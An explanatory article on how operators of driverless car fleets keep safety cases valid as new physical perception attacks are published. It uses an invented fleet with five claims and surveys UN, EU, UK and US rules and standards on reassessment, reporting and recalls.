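# Keeping autonomous vehicle safety cases current as new perception attacks are published

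## What a safety case claims and how a published attack can undermine it

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Companies that operate driverless cars write one to explain why they believe the cars are safe enough for public roads. The system is the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that drive the car without a human driver. The environment is the operational design domain (ODD): the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which engineers designed the ADS to drive. Researchers keep publishing ways to make these cars misperceive the road, and a new paper can cast doubt on a safety case that looked sound when the cars entered service.

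Safety case practice originated in the nuclear industry in the 1950s, according to *Safety Cases*, and researchers worked out its concepts in the 1990s. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) links its wider adoption to disasters such as the Piper Alpha oil platform fire and the Clapham rail crash. Both industries had safety standards at the time, but the designers and operators had failed to show that they had thought about safety systematically. Regulators had mostly prescribed rules, such as construction codes, and checked compliance. Under a safety case regime, the operator has to argue that its system is safe.

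The definition includes "acceptably" because nobody can achieve absolute safety. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) notes that the car industry defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Unreasonable risk is risk that society would judge unacceptable. The stated environment matters just as much. Kelly gives the example of a house brick, which is hard to argue is safe without knowing what someone will do with it.

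### Claims, evidence and the tree that connects them

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the vehicle detects pedestrians in its path". The evidence for it might be a set of test runs with pedestrian dummies. The argument explains why results with dummies on a closed track are a good guide to how well the vehicle detects children on a wet street at dusk. The safety cases that Kelly reviewed often lacked this explanation, so readers had to guess how hundreds of pages of failure analysis related to safety.

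Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, describe safety case arguments as usually inductive, meaning that the premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. They call an argument valid if its premises give enough confidence in the conclusion, and sound if the premises are also true. An argument can lose either property even if its text doesn't change.

Engineers often draw the argument as a tree, using the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which was developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional body, publishes the rules in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A rectangle holds a claim, which GSN calls a goal. The sub-claims that support it sit below, and the branches end in circles that refer to evidence. A parallelogram between a claim and its sub-claims explains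 how they support it. Other shapes hold the context and the assumptions, which are statements the writer deliberately leaves unsupported. Solid arrowheads mark support, and hollow ones link a claim to its context. The arrows may not form a loop, because a claim cannot support itself.

Putting two sub-claims under a claim means asserting that, if both are true, they are enough to establish the claim. That assertion can be wrong even when both sub-claims are true. SCSC also warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true. The drawing does help critics see where they can challenge the argument.

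### How a driverless car perceives, and how someone can interfere

*Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists perception, planning and control as the three main parts of a driverless car's software. Perception works out what is around the car, planning chooses a path, and control steers and brakes to follow it. Mistakes in perception therefore carry through to planning and control.

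Most autonomous vehicle designs combine several kinds of sensor. A stereo camera compares two views of the same scene and calculates distance from the difference between them. LiDAR sends out laser pulses and times their return to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar does something similar with radio waves and also measures speed. Fusion merges these readings into one picture, and tracking follows each object in it over time.

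A perception attack is a deliberate act in the physical world that makes a vehicle's sensors or recognition software misread the surroundings. In *MirrorGuard* (2026), a reflecting board made a LiDAR register a car where there was none, and a simulated vehicle without a defence stopped for it. With the paper's proposed defence, the vehicle kept moving in all ten drives, even against an attacker who knew how the defence worked.

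The board changes the scene in front of the sensor without interfering with the sensor itself. Other attacks target the sensor directly, for instance with lasers or radio signals. *SoK* (2026), a survey of published perception attacks, draws this distinction and rates attacks that use physical objects as the more accessible and scalable threat.

### An example fleet and its five claims

Real safety cases are hard to find. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* states that UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous vehicles, does not require developers to make their safety cases public. In September 2021, the same page described model examples as still in progress. The example used here is therefore an invented fleet.

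The fleet consists of 1,000 driverless cars, each with stereo cameras, LiDAR and radar. Together they drive 1 million km a week (1,000 km per car), or about 52 million km a year. At that rate, an event that happens once in 10 million km will occur roughly every ten weeks. The company's overall claim is that the fleet is acceptably safe in its operational design domain (ODD), and this is supported by five other claims.

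| Claim | Statement | Evidence when the fleet entered service |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | The vehicle avoids obstacles. | Track tests and simulated drives of the whole vehicle |
| C1.1 | Perception places obstacles within tolerance of their true distance. | Comparison of perceived with surveyed distances |
| C1.2 | The other sensors correct an error in any one sensor. | Tests with one sensor switched off or giving false readings |
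| C2 | The vehicle does not brake hard without cause. | Count of needless hard braking during test driving |
| C3 | Known ways of interfering with the sensors need more effort than the assumed attacker has. | Review of attacks published before release |

Two subclaims support C1: perception normally gets distances right (C1.1), and the other sensors compensate when one gets them wrong (C1.2). C2 limits how the car can satisfy C1, because a car that stopped for every shadow would avoid obstacles but would often be hit from behind.

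C3 is a different kind of claim because it concerns people outside the company. Engineers can estimate how often a part will fail, but they have no comparable estimate of how often someone will try to interfere with a car. *Requirements for a Cybersecurity Case Approach*, by Cobos, Ruddle and Sabaliauskaite, describes a common workaround, which is to use the difficulty of an attack as a proxy for its likelihood. The resulting rating, called attack feasibility, reflects the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment the attack needs. C3 therefore assumes that difficult attacks will be rare.

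Kelly advises that a safety case should name its exclusions, and gives sabotage as an example. Developers of driverless cars have less freedom to exclude attackers. The scope of UL 4600 covers misleading sensor data, malicious physical acts and physical attacks such as damage to a sensor, though it leaves the details of information security to other standards (UL, 2023). A developer may still exclude a troublesome condition from the ODD, but must then argue that the exclusion creates no unacceptable risk of its own. An operator can use a weather forecast to keep its cars out of the snow, but has no similar forecast of where someone will use a mirror to mislead the sensors.

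### From a finished document to a maintained argument

Kelly contrasts two ways of producing a safety case. In what he calls the historical view, engineers write the safety case at the end, after designing the system and completing the safety analyses. He lists three problems with this approach. The team may discover late that it can't make a satisfactory argument and has to redesign the system. It may have to defend the design it was given, relying on probabilities where a design feature would have been more convincing. And people may have forgotten the reasons for some safety decisions by the time the argument is written. Kelly retells the story of a plant at Sellafield, a British nuclear site, whose designers worked largely independently of the safety department. Hazards in the first proposal ruled out a convincing safety case, and a new proposal had other serious problems. Only the third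 redesign, which took the safety case into account from the start, produced a plant that anyone could argue was safe.

In the integrated view, the safety argument develops alongside the system. A preliminary safety case follows the requirements review and sets out the intended argument and the kinds of evidence expected. An interim safety case follows the first design and early validation. The operational safety case, with complete evidence, comes just before the system enters service.

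The car industry has been slow to take this up. Loba and colleagues find that "wrapping up" the argument at the end is still widespread, though they base this on their own experience rather than a survey. They also point out that all three of Kelly's stages, even the operational safety case, are limited to the time before deployment, and that Kelly treats maintenance as a separate topic.

Kelly and McDermid observe in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* that a safety argument at release rests largely on predictions of how the system and its operators will behave, so some revision in service is almost inevitable. They write that changes in the outside world can challenge the requirements the argument has to meet, its evidence, or the context it assumes. One of their examples is the warning buzzer in a train cab. The safety argument assumes that drivers heed the buzzer, but if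 it sounds too often, they may learn to cancel it by reflex. The argument then fails even though the buzzer still works.

For this reason, Kelly and McDermid want the safety case to be a "living argument" that people monitor and revise for as long as the vehicles operate. Wagner and Carlan add that an outdated argument is itself harmful because it gives a false sense of safety. They attach measurements called safety performance indicators (SPIs) to the claims, which can show when a claim may be false.

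### What changes when someone publishes an attack

Much familiar vehicle safety work deals with faults in the vehicles themselves. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) catalogues faults in outward-facing sensors, including radar antennas misaligned with their mountings, incorrect correction for lens distortion and wrong colour settings. Such faults leave traces in the car, so a mechanic can find and repair them, and their rate in the first hundred cars helps estimate their rate in the next nine hundred.

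Once an attack is published, strangers know how to interfere with the car, even though the car is unchanged, every sensor still meets its specification and every test report in the safety case is still accurate. Past mileage is a poor guide to what they will do, because a fleet can drive 50 million km before anyone thinks of an attack and then meet it several times in a month on one street. Cobos and colleagues conclude that developers can deal with foreseeable threats before launch, but that human ingenuity makes unforeseen ones highly likely, so assurance has to continue for the whole life of the vehicle.

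C3 is the claim most directly exposed to a published attack, because publication alone can make it false. An attack that once took months of expert work may take much less once the method is public, and an attack that was missing from the company's review is now known. Even if nobody ever tries the attack on a real road, the safety case now contains a defeater, which is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or the step from the evidence to the claim.

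Research already bears on the other claims too. For C1.1, Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2026), in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale*, made physical objects that caused stereo vision software to produce wrong distances. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) reports that a defect on one side of a commercial stereo camera shifted the joint distance estimate even though the other side was clean, so the second view did not catch the error. Countermeasures only partly reduced the shift; in daylight, two of them left roughly 30 to 45 percent of it.

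The protection that C1.2 seems to offer here depends heavily on the sensors failing independently, so that the LiDAR and the radar can overrule a confused camera. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the camera and the LiDAR each badly misplace one obstacle in 10,000, independently of each other. Both then misplace the same obstacle once in 100 million (1/10,000 × 1/10,000). If someone sets up an object that fools the camera every time, the chance that both sensors are wrong there rises to the LiDAR's own one in 10,000, ten thousand times higher than before. If the object also disturbs the LiDAR, the two error rates can no longer be multiplied to get the chance that both fail.

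A correct LiDAR reading does not guarantee correct perception either, because the fusion software has to choose which sensor to rely on. According to *SoK*, the safety of perception depends on this logic, and only six studies attack it. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests it by leaving the camera image unchanged and feeding the fusion software radar data with wrong distances, ghost objects or missing objects, at increasing severity. In some of its tests for C1.2, the invented company switched a sensor off, which is a much milder test than having the sensor supply false but plausible data.

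The mirror attack bears on C2 because a phantom car could make the vehicle brake for something that is not there. But a result from someone else's hardware or a simulator does not prove how these 1,000 cars would react. Their cameras and fusion software may differ from those in the experiment, and a wrong distance may last too briefly to matter. For example, C1.1 can fail for half a second while C1 still holds because the car was going to stop anyway. Many papers do not measure system-level effects, which are changes in what the whole vehicle does. When such a paper appears, the company cannot tell whether its own cars would react in the same way, because its evidence for C1.1 comes from tests that nobody was trying to disturb.

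## Which rules require vehicles in service to be reassessed

When engineers cannot tell whether a published attack works on their own cars, the law may require them to run tests to find out, depending on where the cars drive and how the authorities there classify the attack. None of the main laws and regulations sets a deadline that starts when an attack is published, but some require a company to assess a new threat before anyone has used it. A company usually has to fix its cars only after someone, in most cases the company itself, has concluded that the risk is too high.

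Much of the world regulates vehicles through type approval, which the European Union's framework law (2024) defines as an authority's certification that a type of vehicle meets the relevant requirements. In the United States, manufacturers instead certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) pursues defects once the vehicles are on the road. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, described this arrangement in comments to NHTSA and warned that a safety case could become mere paperwork there if nobody outside the company examined it.

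### UN Regulation 155 and new threats

UN Regulation 155, on vehicle cyber security, comes closest to requiring reassessment of vehicles in service solely because a paper has described a new attack. Countries negotiate such regulations at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) and then apply them at home. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) lists cyber security requirements as compulsory in the EU, China and Japan, proposed in Australia and still developing in the United States.

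UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires a manufacturer to run a cyber security management system, a set of processes for finding and treating the risk of cyber-attacks. The manufacturer must satisfy an approval authority that the system works and keep it running until the last vehicle of the type is out of service.

Paragraph 7.2.2.2(f) requires the manufacturer to have processes that keep its risk assessment current. Paragraph 7.2.2.2(g) requires processes to monitor for and respond to cyber-attacks, threats and vulnerabilities, and to check whether existing security measures still work against new threats and vulnerabilities. Both requirements apply even if no incident has occurred. The regulation defines a threat as a potential cause of an unwanted incident and a vulnerability as a weakness that a threat can exploit, so a paper can reveal both before anyone has tried the attack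 on a public road.

The duty to fix an attack is separate from the duty to assess it. Paragraph 7.2.2.3 requires the manufacturer to mitigate threats "within a reasonable timeframe", but only those that require a response under its own categories. The regulation sets no number of days and gives no method for calculating one. A reasonable time is presumably shorter for an attack that needs only a sheet of printed card than for one that needs a large amount of laboratory equipment. The manufacturer makes that judgement first, and the authority may review it much later.

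Paragraph 7.2.2.4 requires the monitoring to be continual and to include vehicles after their first registration. The manufacturer must be able to detect attacks from vehicle data and logs while respecting drivers' privacy. Paragraph 7.3.7 requires the vehicles themselves to have measures that detect and prevent attacks, support the monitoring, and supply data for later investigation. Perception attacks can be hard to identify from logs, because a log may show only that the software detected a car and braked for it, as it would if the car were real.

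Under paragraph 7.4, the manufacturer must report the results of its monitoring at least once a year, "or more frequently if relevant", and confirm that its security measures are still effective. If a paper on a new attack appears the day after a yearly report, the authority might not hear about it from the manufacturer for almost twelve months. If the authority finds the report or the response inadequate, it can withdraw the certificate for the management system, which can lead to the vehicle losing its approval.

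Nearly all of this wording concerns processes. If an authority learned that a manufacturer had overlooked one important paper, it would have evidence of weak monitoring but would still have to decide whether the process as a whole fell short. A manufacturer that read the paper and recorded its reasons for doing nothing would be in a better position than one that never read it, even if its decision turned out to be wrong.

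### Is a sticker a cyber threat?

These duties apply only if the attack is a matter of cyber security. The regulation defines cyber security as a condition in which vehicles and their functions are protected from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", but it does not define a cyber threat. A sticker on a road sign changes no component of the car, and the camera records the sign and sticker accurately. The regulation therefore does not cover the sticker on a narrow reading, but it does on a wider one, because the sticker disrupts a vehicle function by exploiting a weakness in software that runs on an electronic component.

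Annex 5 lists threats that every manufacturer has to consider, and several entries come close to covering perception attacks but do not clearly cover them. Entry 4.1 covers forged messages, such as false signals from other vehicles or from navigation satellites. Its group heading is broader ("messages or data received by the vehicle"), but the whole group concerns communication channels, and a road sign is not one in the ordinary sense. Entry 6.1, on accepting information from an untrusted source, has the same limitation.

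Entry 16.3 covers "interference with short range wireless systems or sensors". Radio signals aimed at a radar fit that wording well, and light projected into a camera or a LiDAR arguably fits too. The heading is again a difficulty because it concerns connectivity, and "short range wireless" could describe the sensors as well as the systems.

The most useful entry is 32.1. One of its examples is using a magnet to mislead a sensor connected to the gearbox. The magnet changes what the sensor measures without altering any software, much as a misleading object changes what a camera records. The comparison is imperfect because using the magnet requires access to the car, whereas a sticker can be placed on a road sign. Annex 5 pairs this entry with preventing and detecting unauthorised access, which would not stop someone from putting a sticker on a sign in a public street. Comparing data from different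 sources, the mitigation listed for tampering with monitoring systems (entry 20.3), fits better. The invented company relies on the same idea in C1.2, its claim that the other sensors correct an error in any one of them.

An attack that matches no listed threat can still be covered, because paragraph 7.3.3 requires the manufacturer to consider the listed threats "as well as any other relevant risk". If the listed mitigation is irrelevant or insufficient, paragraph 7.3.4 requires another appropriate one. Whether an unlisted attack is covered therefore depends on the meaning of "relevant". A manufacturer could argue that only cyber risks are relevant to a cyber security regulation, but that argument also depends on the undefined term.

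Light or radio signals aimed at a sensor probably fall within the regulation. The case for stickers and mirrors is weaker but still good, because the gearbox magnet shows that the drafters considered physical ways to deceive sensors. An approval authority could reasonably disagree. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, UNECE's working party on automated vehicles (GRVA) approved a supplement in September 2026 that clarifies the regulation's scope. A company should check the supplement's wording before relying on either reading.

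### The new UN rules on automated driving

Two other UN instruments cover the safety of the ADS as a whole, so the distinction between cyber security and other risks matters less under them. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reproduces the record of the June 2026 session that adopted them. Global Technical Regulation 26 passed on 24 June by consensus of twelve parties, including the United States, China, the EU and Japan, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. UN Regulation 185 puts the same technical requirements into the form that type-approval countries use.

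Neither Regulation 185 nor the global technical regulation had direct legal force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of Regulation 185 on 30 July, which opened a six-month period for objections. Unless more than a fifth of the countries object, the regulation will be adopted and enter into force when that period ends, no earlier than late January 2027. The global regulation depends on national lawmaking. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country is expected to start bringing some or all of it into national law, and to explain in writing if it cannot.

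The rules depend less on pass/fail tests than older vehicle regulations do. Japan's representative told the World Forum, the UNECE body that votes on them, that they lean more on three other elements, according to the record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026):

- **Safety case.** The manufacturer submits one to show that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk.
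- **Safety management system.** The manufacturer runs processes for managing risk over the whole life of the ADS, and UN News (2026) reports that auditors must check them.
- **In-service monitoring and reporting.** The manufacturer tracks how the vehicles perform on the road and reports to the authorities.

The draft that Consumer Reports reviewed has three tiers of reporting: prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on critical and significant ones, and periodic reports on broader trends. An occurrence is something that happens to a vehicle in use, so the publication of a paper describing an attack does not count as one. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) says the monitoring is meant to give early warning that a system responds differently from the one that passed its assessment before release, but monitoring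 a car that has never been exposed to the attack cannot give that warning.

Even a real attack might not trigger an urgent report. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, complained that the draft's thresholds were too broad because they counted any injury that needed medical attention and any vehicle that needed towing. But a car that brakes hard for an object that isn't there and then drives on meets neither condition.

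The safety case is a more promising basis for a duty to respond to a published attack. It must address "reasonably foreseeable" situations. The Alliance objected that the draft gave no way to measure foreseeability, but publication makes an attack easier to foresee by any measure. A manufacturer could plausibly claim in 2024 that nobody would think of a particular trick with a mirror, but would struggle to claim that after reading a paper about one. Consumer Reports interprets the combination of safety case and management system as an acknowledgement that a document written once is not enough. However, the changes it names are software updates and wider operating domains, which the company introduces and can plan for.

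### When a performance issue becomes an unreasonable risk

Much depends on what counts as an unreasonable risk, which drafters were still arguing about while the rules went to a vote. In May 2026 SAE, an engineering standards body, proposed new wording for the guidance that accompanies the reporting rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a performance issue would count as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity showed that it posed such a risk within the declared ODD. The factors listed in the guidance would be examples to consider, and none would prove an unreasonable risk by itself.

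This is sensible for ordinary limitations. A car that occasionally misjudges a puddle shouldn't trigger an emergency report. But the observed frequency of a newly published attack is zero until somebody tries it. Averages over the whole fleet can also hide the problem. Suppose someone leaves a misleading object on a street that 40 of the invented company's cars use in one day, and one pass in ten ends in needless hard braking. That makes four events (40 × 1/10). If nothing else happens that year, the fleet's rate is only one event in 13 million km (52 million ÷ 4), even though the rate on that street was one in ten passes.

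An SAE-style analysis could still handle this if the company estimated how often people might try the attack instead of counting past attempts. The company would then need the same kind of uncertain attack feasibility rating that C3 already depends on.

Other proposals would also affect how much the guidance demands. GlobalAutoRegs records that the European Commission suggested deleting the word "expected" from an explanation of reportable occurrences so that the explanation would not imply an obligation. Another proposal, listed by GlobalAutoRegs for a June workshop, would have manufacturers systematically analyse safety after deployment without requiring corrective action after every analysis. This is a reasonable approach to published attacks, since a manufacturer would have to investigate each one but could close the matter if its vehicles proved unaffected.

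The draft global regulation also requires the ADS to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Consumer Reports and the Alliance, which disagree about much else, both point out that nobody has settled how to measure this. The requirement is still helpful as a rough test for attacks. If someone paints false lane markings that would send a careful driver into a ditch, the car's failure is little evidence of a flaw in its design. But a car that brakes at full force because of a pattern people barely notice has done worse than the human driver would.

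The rules will keep changing. In October 2026 the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no provision for assessing them (GlobalAutoRegs). The European Commission proposed an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet (GlobalAutoRegs). Such a plan would be useful against perception attacks, because cars with the same software tend to share weaknesses. The drafting group's timetable runs to October 2028 (GlobalAutoRegs), so companies cannot count on the plan becoming compulsory soon.

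### European Union and United Kingdom

The EU already has approval rules for fully automated vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), last consolidated in March 2026, rests on the same principle of freedom from unreasonable safety risk. According to its recitals, manufacturers must have a safety management system and report specified data from vehicles in use to the approval authorities. The reporting again depends on events on the road. A paper on a new attack is relevant because the management system must address safety gaps found after registration.

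The EU's framework law on vehicle approval, Regulation 2018/858, sets a much shorter deadline. Under Article 14, a manufacturer whose vehicle presents a serious risk must immediately give the authorities detailed information about it. If the vehicle does not conform to the rules, the manufacturer must also immediately correct, withdraw or recall it. The deadline runs from when the risk exists, though the manufacturer will usually know of the risk only after testing. A manufacturer that has only read about an attack has no serious risk to report yet, but it very likely has one once track tests show that its own car swerves into oncoming traffic.

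*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) also lists the EU's AI Act, which requires monitoring after sale, among the rules for automated driving. The Act's direct effect is limited because it leaves most requirements for type-approved vehicles to the vehicle legislation.

In Great Britain, under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises a vehicle if it passes a "self-driving test", meaning it can drive itself safely and legally. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and the Act ties the government's safety principles to the standard of careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised vehicle has an authorised self-driving entity, the company responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the test.

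This duty does not depend on an occurrence, so the company has a problem as soon as a published attack means that the vehicle no longer drives to an acceptably safe standard, even if nobody has used the attack. It is less clear how far the standard accounts for malicious people, and much of the detail is left to secondary legislation. The government planned to have the full regime working in the second half of 2027.

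### Defects and recalls in the United States

American law requires manufacturers to recall vehicles with safety defects, but it imposes no general duty to maintain a safety case. The key phrase is again "unreasonable risk", as the statute NHTSA enforces protects the public against unreasonable risk of accidents "because of the design, construction, or performance of a motor vehicle". NHTSA treats an ADS as motor vehicle equipment, so the company that makes one has recall duties even if another company built the car.

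A manufacturer that decides that a defect is safety-related must report it to NHTSA within five working days, and must then notify owners and provide a remedy. If a company reads a paper in March, tests its cars in April and makes its decision on a Monday in May, the report is due the following Monday. There is no fixed deadline for making the decision. The company can't gain time by refusing to decide, though, because courts have held that the duty also arises when a manufacturer should have recognised the defect.

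The meaning of "because of" can be disputed. A company could say that the person who set up the mirror caused the crash, just as a person who drops a brick from a bridge causes the damage to a windscreen. NHTSA could answer that the brick would break any windscreen, while the mirror causes a crash only because of how this car perceives the road. That answer is somewhat persuasive if other cars, or human drivers, pass the same mirror without trouble.

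NHTSA does not have to wait for injuries before it acts. In a September 2016 enforcement bulletin on automated technologies, it said that its task includes addressing emerging and contingent risks, and it treated software as something that can contain a defect. A draft it had published for comment that April went further on security weaknesses, listing factors for judging whether one posed an unreasonable risk: the time since its discovery, the expertise and equipment an attacker would need, how accessible knowledge of the system was, and the window of opportunity. These are close to the factors in an attack feasibility rating. A detailed paper can immediately change at least two of them, the expertise an attacker needs and the accessibility of knowledge about the system.

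In the best-known precedent, researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed a journalist in July 2015 that they could remotely take control of a moving Jeep Cherokee through its internet-connected entertainment system. Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles three days after the journalist's article appeared. The company knew of no injuries from such an attack, described the recall as a precaution, and maintained that it had found no defect.

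The case shows how quickly a manufacturer can act when nobody has been hurt, but it did not establish that a paper alone obliges a company to recall vehicles. The researchers had been in contact with Fiat Chrysler for months, and a software fix was ready before publication. The attack was also unusually alarming because one person could in principle have reached vehicles across the country remotely. Someone attacking with a sticker or a mirror has to be on the right street and affects only the cars that pass, which limits the overall harm but does little to protect the people in those cars. A perception weakness may also have no quick fix, which makes it harder for a company to announce a recall and a remedy together.

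NHTSA's reporting order for automated vehicles doesn't fill the gap, because it is triggered by crashes. In March 2026, the agency asked for approval to continue this reporting for three more years in a reduced form focused on critical safety information (NHTSA, 2026). Consumer Reports wants the reports to include the distance driven and whether the car stopped itself or received remote help. These details could help investigators recognise interference after a crash.

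On 31 July 2026 NHTSA opened a year-long consultation on new voluntary guidance for automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The possible chapters include safety cases, safety management systems and continuous safety monitoring, but cyber security is not listed. Because the guidance is voluntary, it will not require any reassessment even if NHTSA adds cyber security.

Litigation may discourage companies from writing down their doubts. The Alliance warned NHTSA that safety cases and related records would create a large body of evidence that opponents in a lawsuit could demand, and it asked for protection against internal safety analyses being used as admissions. The concern is understandable, but broad protection would also make it harder for injured people to find out that a company knew about an attack and did nothing.

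California also requires permits. Since 2018, its Department of Motor Vehicles has required companies to certify that their vehicles can detect and respond to cyber-attacks, unauthorised intrusions and false vehicle control commands. An attack that uses a sticker fits this wording poorly because the sticker sends the car no command. Permit holders must report collisions within ten days, and the department can suspend a permit if it considers the vehicles unsafe. In 2025, the department proposed extending reporting to events short of a collision, such as cars getting stuck in traffic. The publication of a paper is not itself a reportable event, although the department could use a paper as a reason to question a permit holder.

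### What voluntary standards add

Standards bodies go into more detail than most legislators about what should happen after release. Under the American standard UL 4600, a company should keep its safety case valid over the vehicle's life, using safety performance indicators and feedback from the field. The standard's scope includes malicious physical acts, so the company should consider new perception attacks.

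ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system's abilities fall short, for instance when a camera performs poorly in low sun. It requires the company to monitor vehicles in the field for such shortcomings and evaluate any it finds. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity engineering and includes a procedure for monitoring new threats. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles and extends their safety argument into operation. ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems and their safety after deployment.

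A perception attack can easily go unhandled under both ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* describes ISO 21448 as covering performance limitations and foreseeable misuse, and ISO/SAE 21434 as covering threat analysis and security goals. A sticker attack deliberately exploits a performance limitation. The safety team may pass it to the security team because there is an attacker, and the security team may pass it back because nobody has broken into a system. A company can avoid this by naming one person to receive every new attack, whichever standard seems to apply.

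These standards are not binding on their own, but they can gain force indirectly. A customer can require one in a contract, and a court can treat it as evidence of what a careful company would have done. Regulation 155 names ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434 as examples of the specialist knowledge that approval authorities need. The Alliance asked NHTSA to accept compliance with established standards as meeting the corresponding parts of the global regulation.

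### Triggers, deadlines and recipients

When a new paper describes an attack, the company running the invented fleet is clearly required to assess it only where Regulation 155 applies and the authority accepts that the attack is a cyber threat. In the United States, no rule requires the company to open an investigation when the paper appears, but it would have strong reasons to do so, because it could later be accused of failing to recognise a defect it should have recognised. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

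| Instrument | What starts the duty | Deadline | Recipient | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | A new cyber threat or vulnerability, even without an incident | Continual monitoring; mitigation in a "reasonable timeframe"; report at least yearly | Approval authority or its technical service | Binding where a country applies it, including the EU |
| UN Regulation 185 | Reportable occurrences; continuing safety management | Prompt, short-term and periodic reports | Approval authority | Not in force before late January 2027 |
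| Global Technical Regulation 26 | As for Regulation 185 | As for Regulation 185 | Depends on national law | None until a country adopts it |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Reportable events in use; safety gaps found after registration | Depends on the type of report | Type-approval authority | Binding for fully automated vehicles |
| EU Regulation 2018/858, Article 14 | A serious risk or a failure to conform | Immediately | Approval authorities, and market surveillance authorities for a serious risk | Binding |
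| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Any change that means the vehicle may no longer pass the self-driving test | Depends on the authorisation requirements | The authorising minister | Enacted, but not yet fully in operation |
| US defect and recall law | The manufacturer determines, or should have determined, that a safety defect exists | Five working days to report | NHTSA, then owners | Binding |
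| NHTSA's crash reporting order | A reportable crash | Five days for serious crashes, monthly for others | NHTSA | Binding on the companies it names |
| NHTSA's planned ADS guidance | Not yet written | None | None | Voluntary |
| California permit rules | A collision | Ten days | Department of Motor Vehicles | Binding on permit holders |
| UL 4600, ISO 21448, ISO/SAE 21434, ISO/PAS 8800, ISO/TS 5083 | New information that bears on safety or security | The company sets its own | Usually internal | Voluntary unless a contract or law adopts them |

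## Finding new attacks and deciding which ones matter

ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, lets a company set its own deadlines but fixes the order of the work. New information about attacks goes through four steps:

1. Monitoring. The company chooses its sources and sets triggers, such as the name of a sensor or a supplier, that decide which items an analyst has to read. An item that concerns the company's vehicles becomes a "cybersecurity event".
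2. Event evaluation. Engineers look for a weakness behind the event, meaning a defect or characteristic of the vehicle that can lead to unwanted behaviour.
3. Vulnerability analysis. Engineers work out whether an attacker could exploit the weakness, which would make it a vulnerability. If they decide that it isn't one, they have to write down why.
4. Vulnerability management. The company assesses the risk and treats it until no unreasonable risk remains, or simply applies a fix if one is available.

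No company can test every published attack on a track, so it should drop most of them earlier, but it risks dropping one that matters. In one of the standard's examples for step 3, a company can stop treating a weakness as a vulnerability because its attack feasibility is very low. Analysts usually estimate feasibility at a desk, so a company can drop an attack before anyone has tried it on a car.

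### Where new attacks first appear

Companies learn of many software flaws from public databases. The best known is CVE, where each record names a product and its affected versions, so an operator can check the records against a list of the software in its cars. Perception attacks rarely fit this format. When a pattern causes errors in a whole family of distance-measuring methods, the flaw has no single vendor or faulty version, and often no patch. An operator that only searched CVE for the names of its cameras would probably miss most perception attacks.

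Researchers usually publish these attacks as academic papers. *SoK* surveyed papers from conferences in security (such as USENIX Security and CCS), computer vision (CVPR and ICCV), robotics (CoRL and ICRA) and mobile computing (MobiCom and SenSys). A car company's security team may follow only the security conferences. Two attacks on stereo vision appeared at general AI conferences instead, Zhao and colleagues' at AAAI and *DepthVanish* at NeurIPS.

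Operators that wait for conferences also learn of attacks late. Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) posted *Illusion of Depth*, the paper that the invented company now has to deal with, on the preprint server arXiv on 14 September. CCS, the conference that accepted it, was not until November. An operator that waited for the proceedings would have seen the paper about two months after the method became public. Blogs can be slow too. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, wrote on 30 September about a study presented in August at VehicleSec, a symposium on vehicle security.

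Researchers may also warn a manufacturer privately before they publish. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, works well when one company is responsible for the flaw. For example, USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026) describes a team that found flaws in two Xiaomi electric scooters and told Xiaomi, which acknowledged and addressed them. It is less clear whom to tell about a perception attack. The makers of the tested cameras are obvious candidates, but researchers have no reason to think of a fleet operator that buys similar cameras elsewhere. The operator is more likely to be warned if it publishes a contact address for researchers and requires its suppliers to pass on any warnings they receive.

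Auto-ISAC, the car industry's information-sharing organisation, partly fills this gap. Its members exchange threat reports in confidence, so a warning to one carmaker can reach the others if that carmaker chooses to share it. An operator has to join to benefit.

### The range of attacks published in 2026

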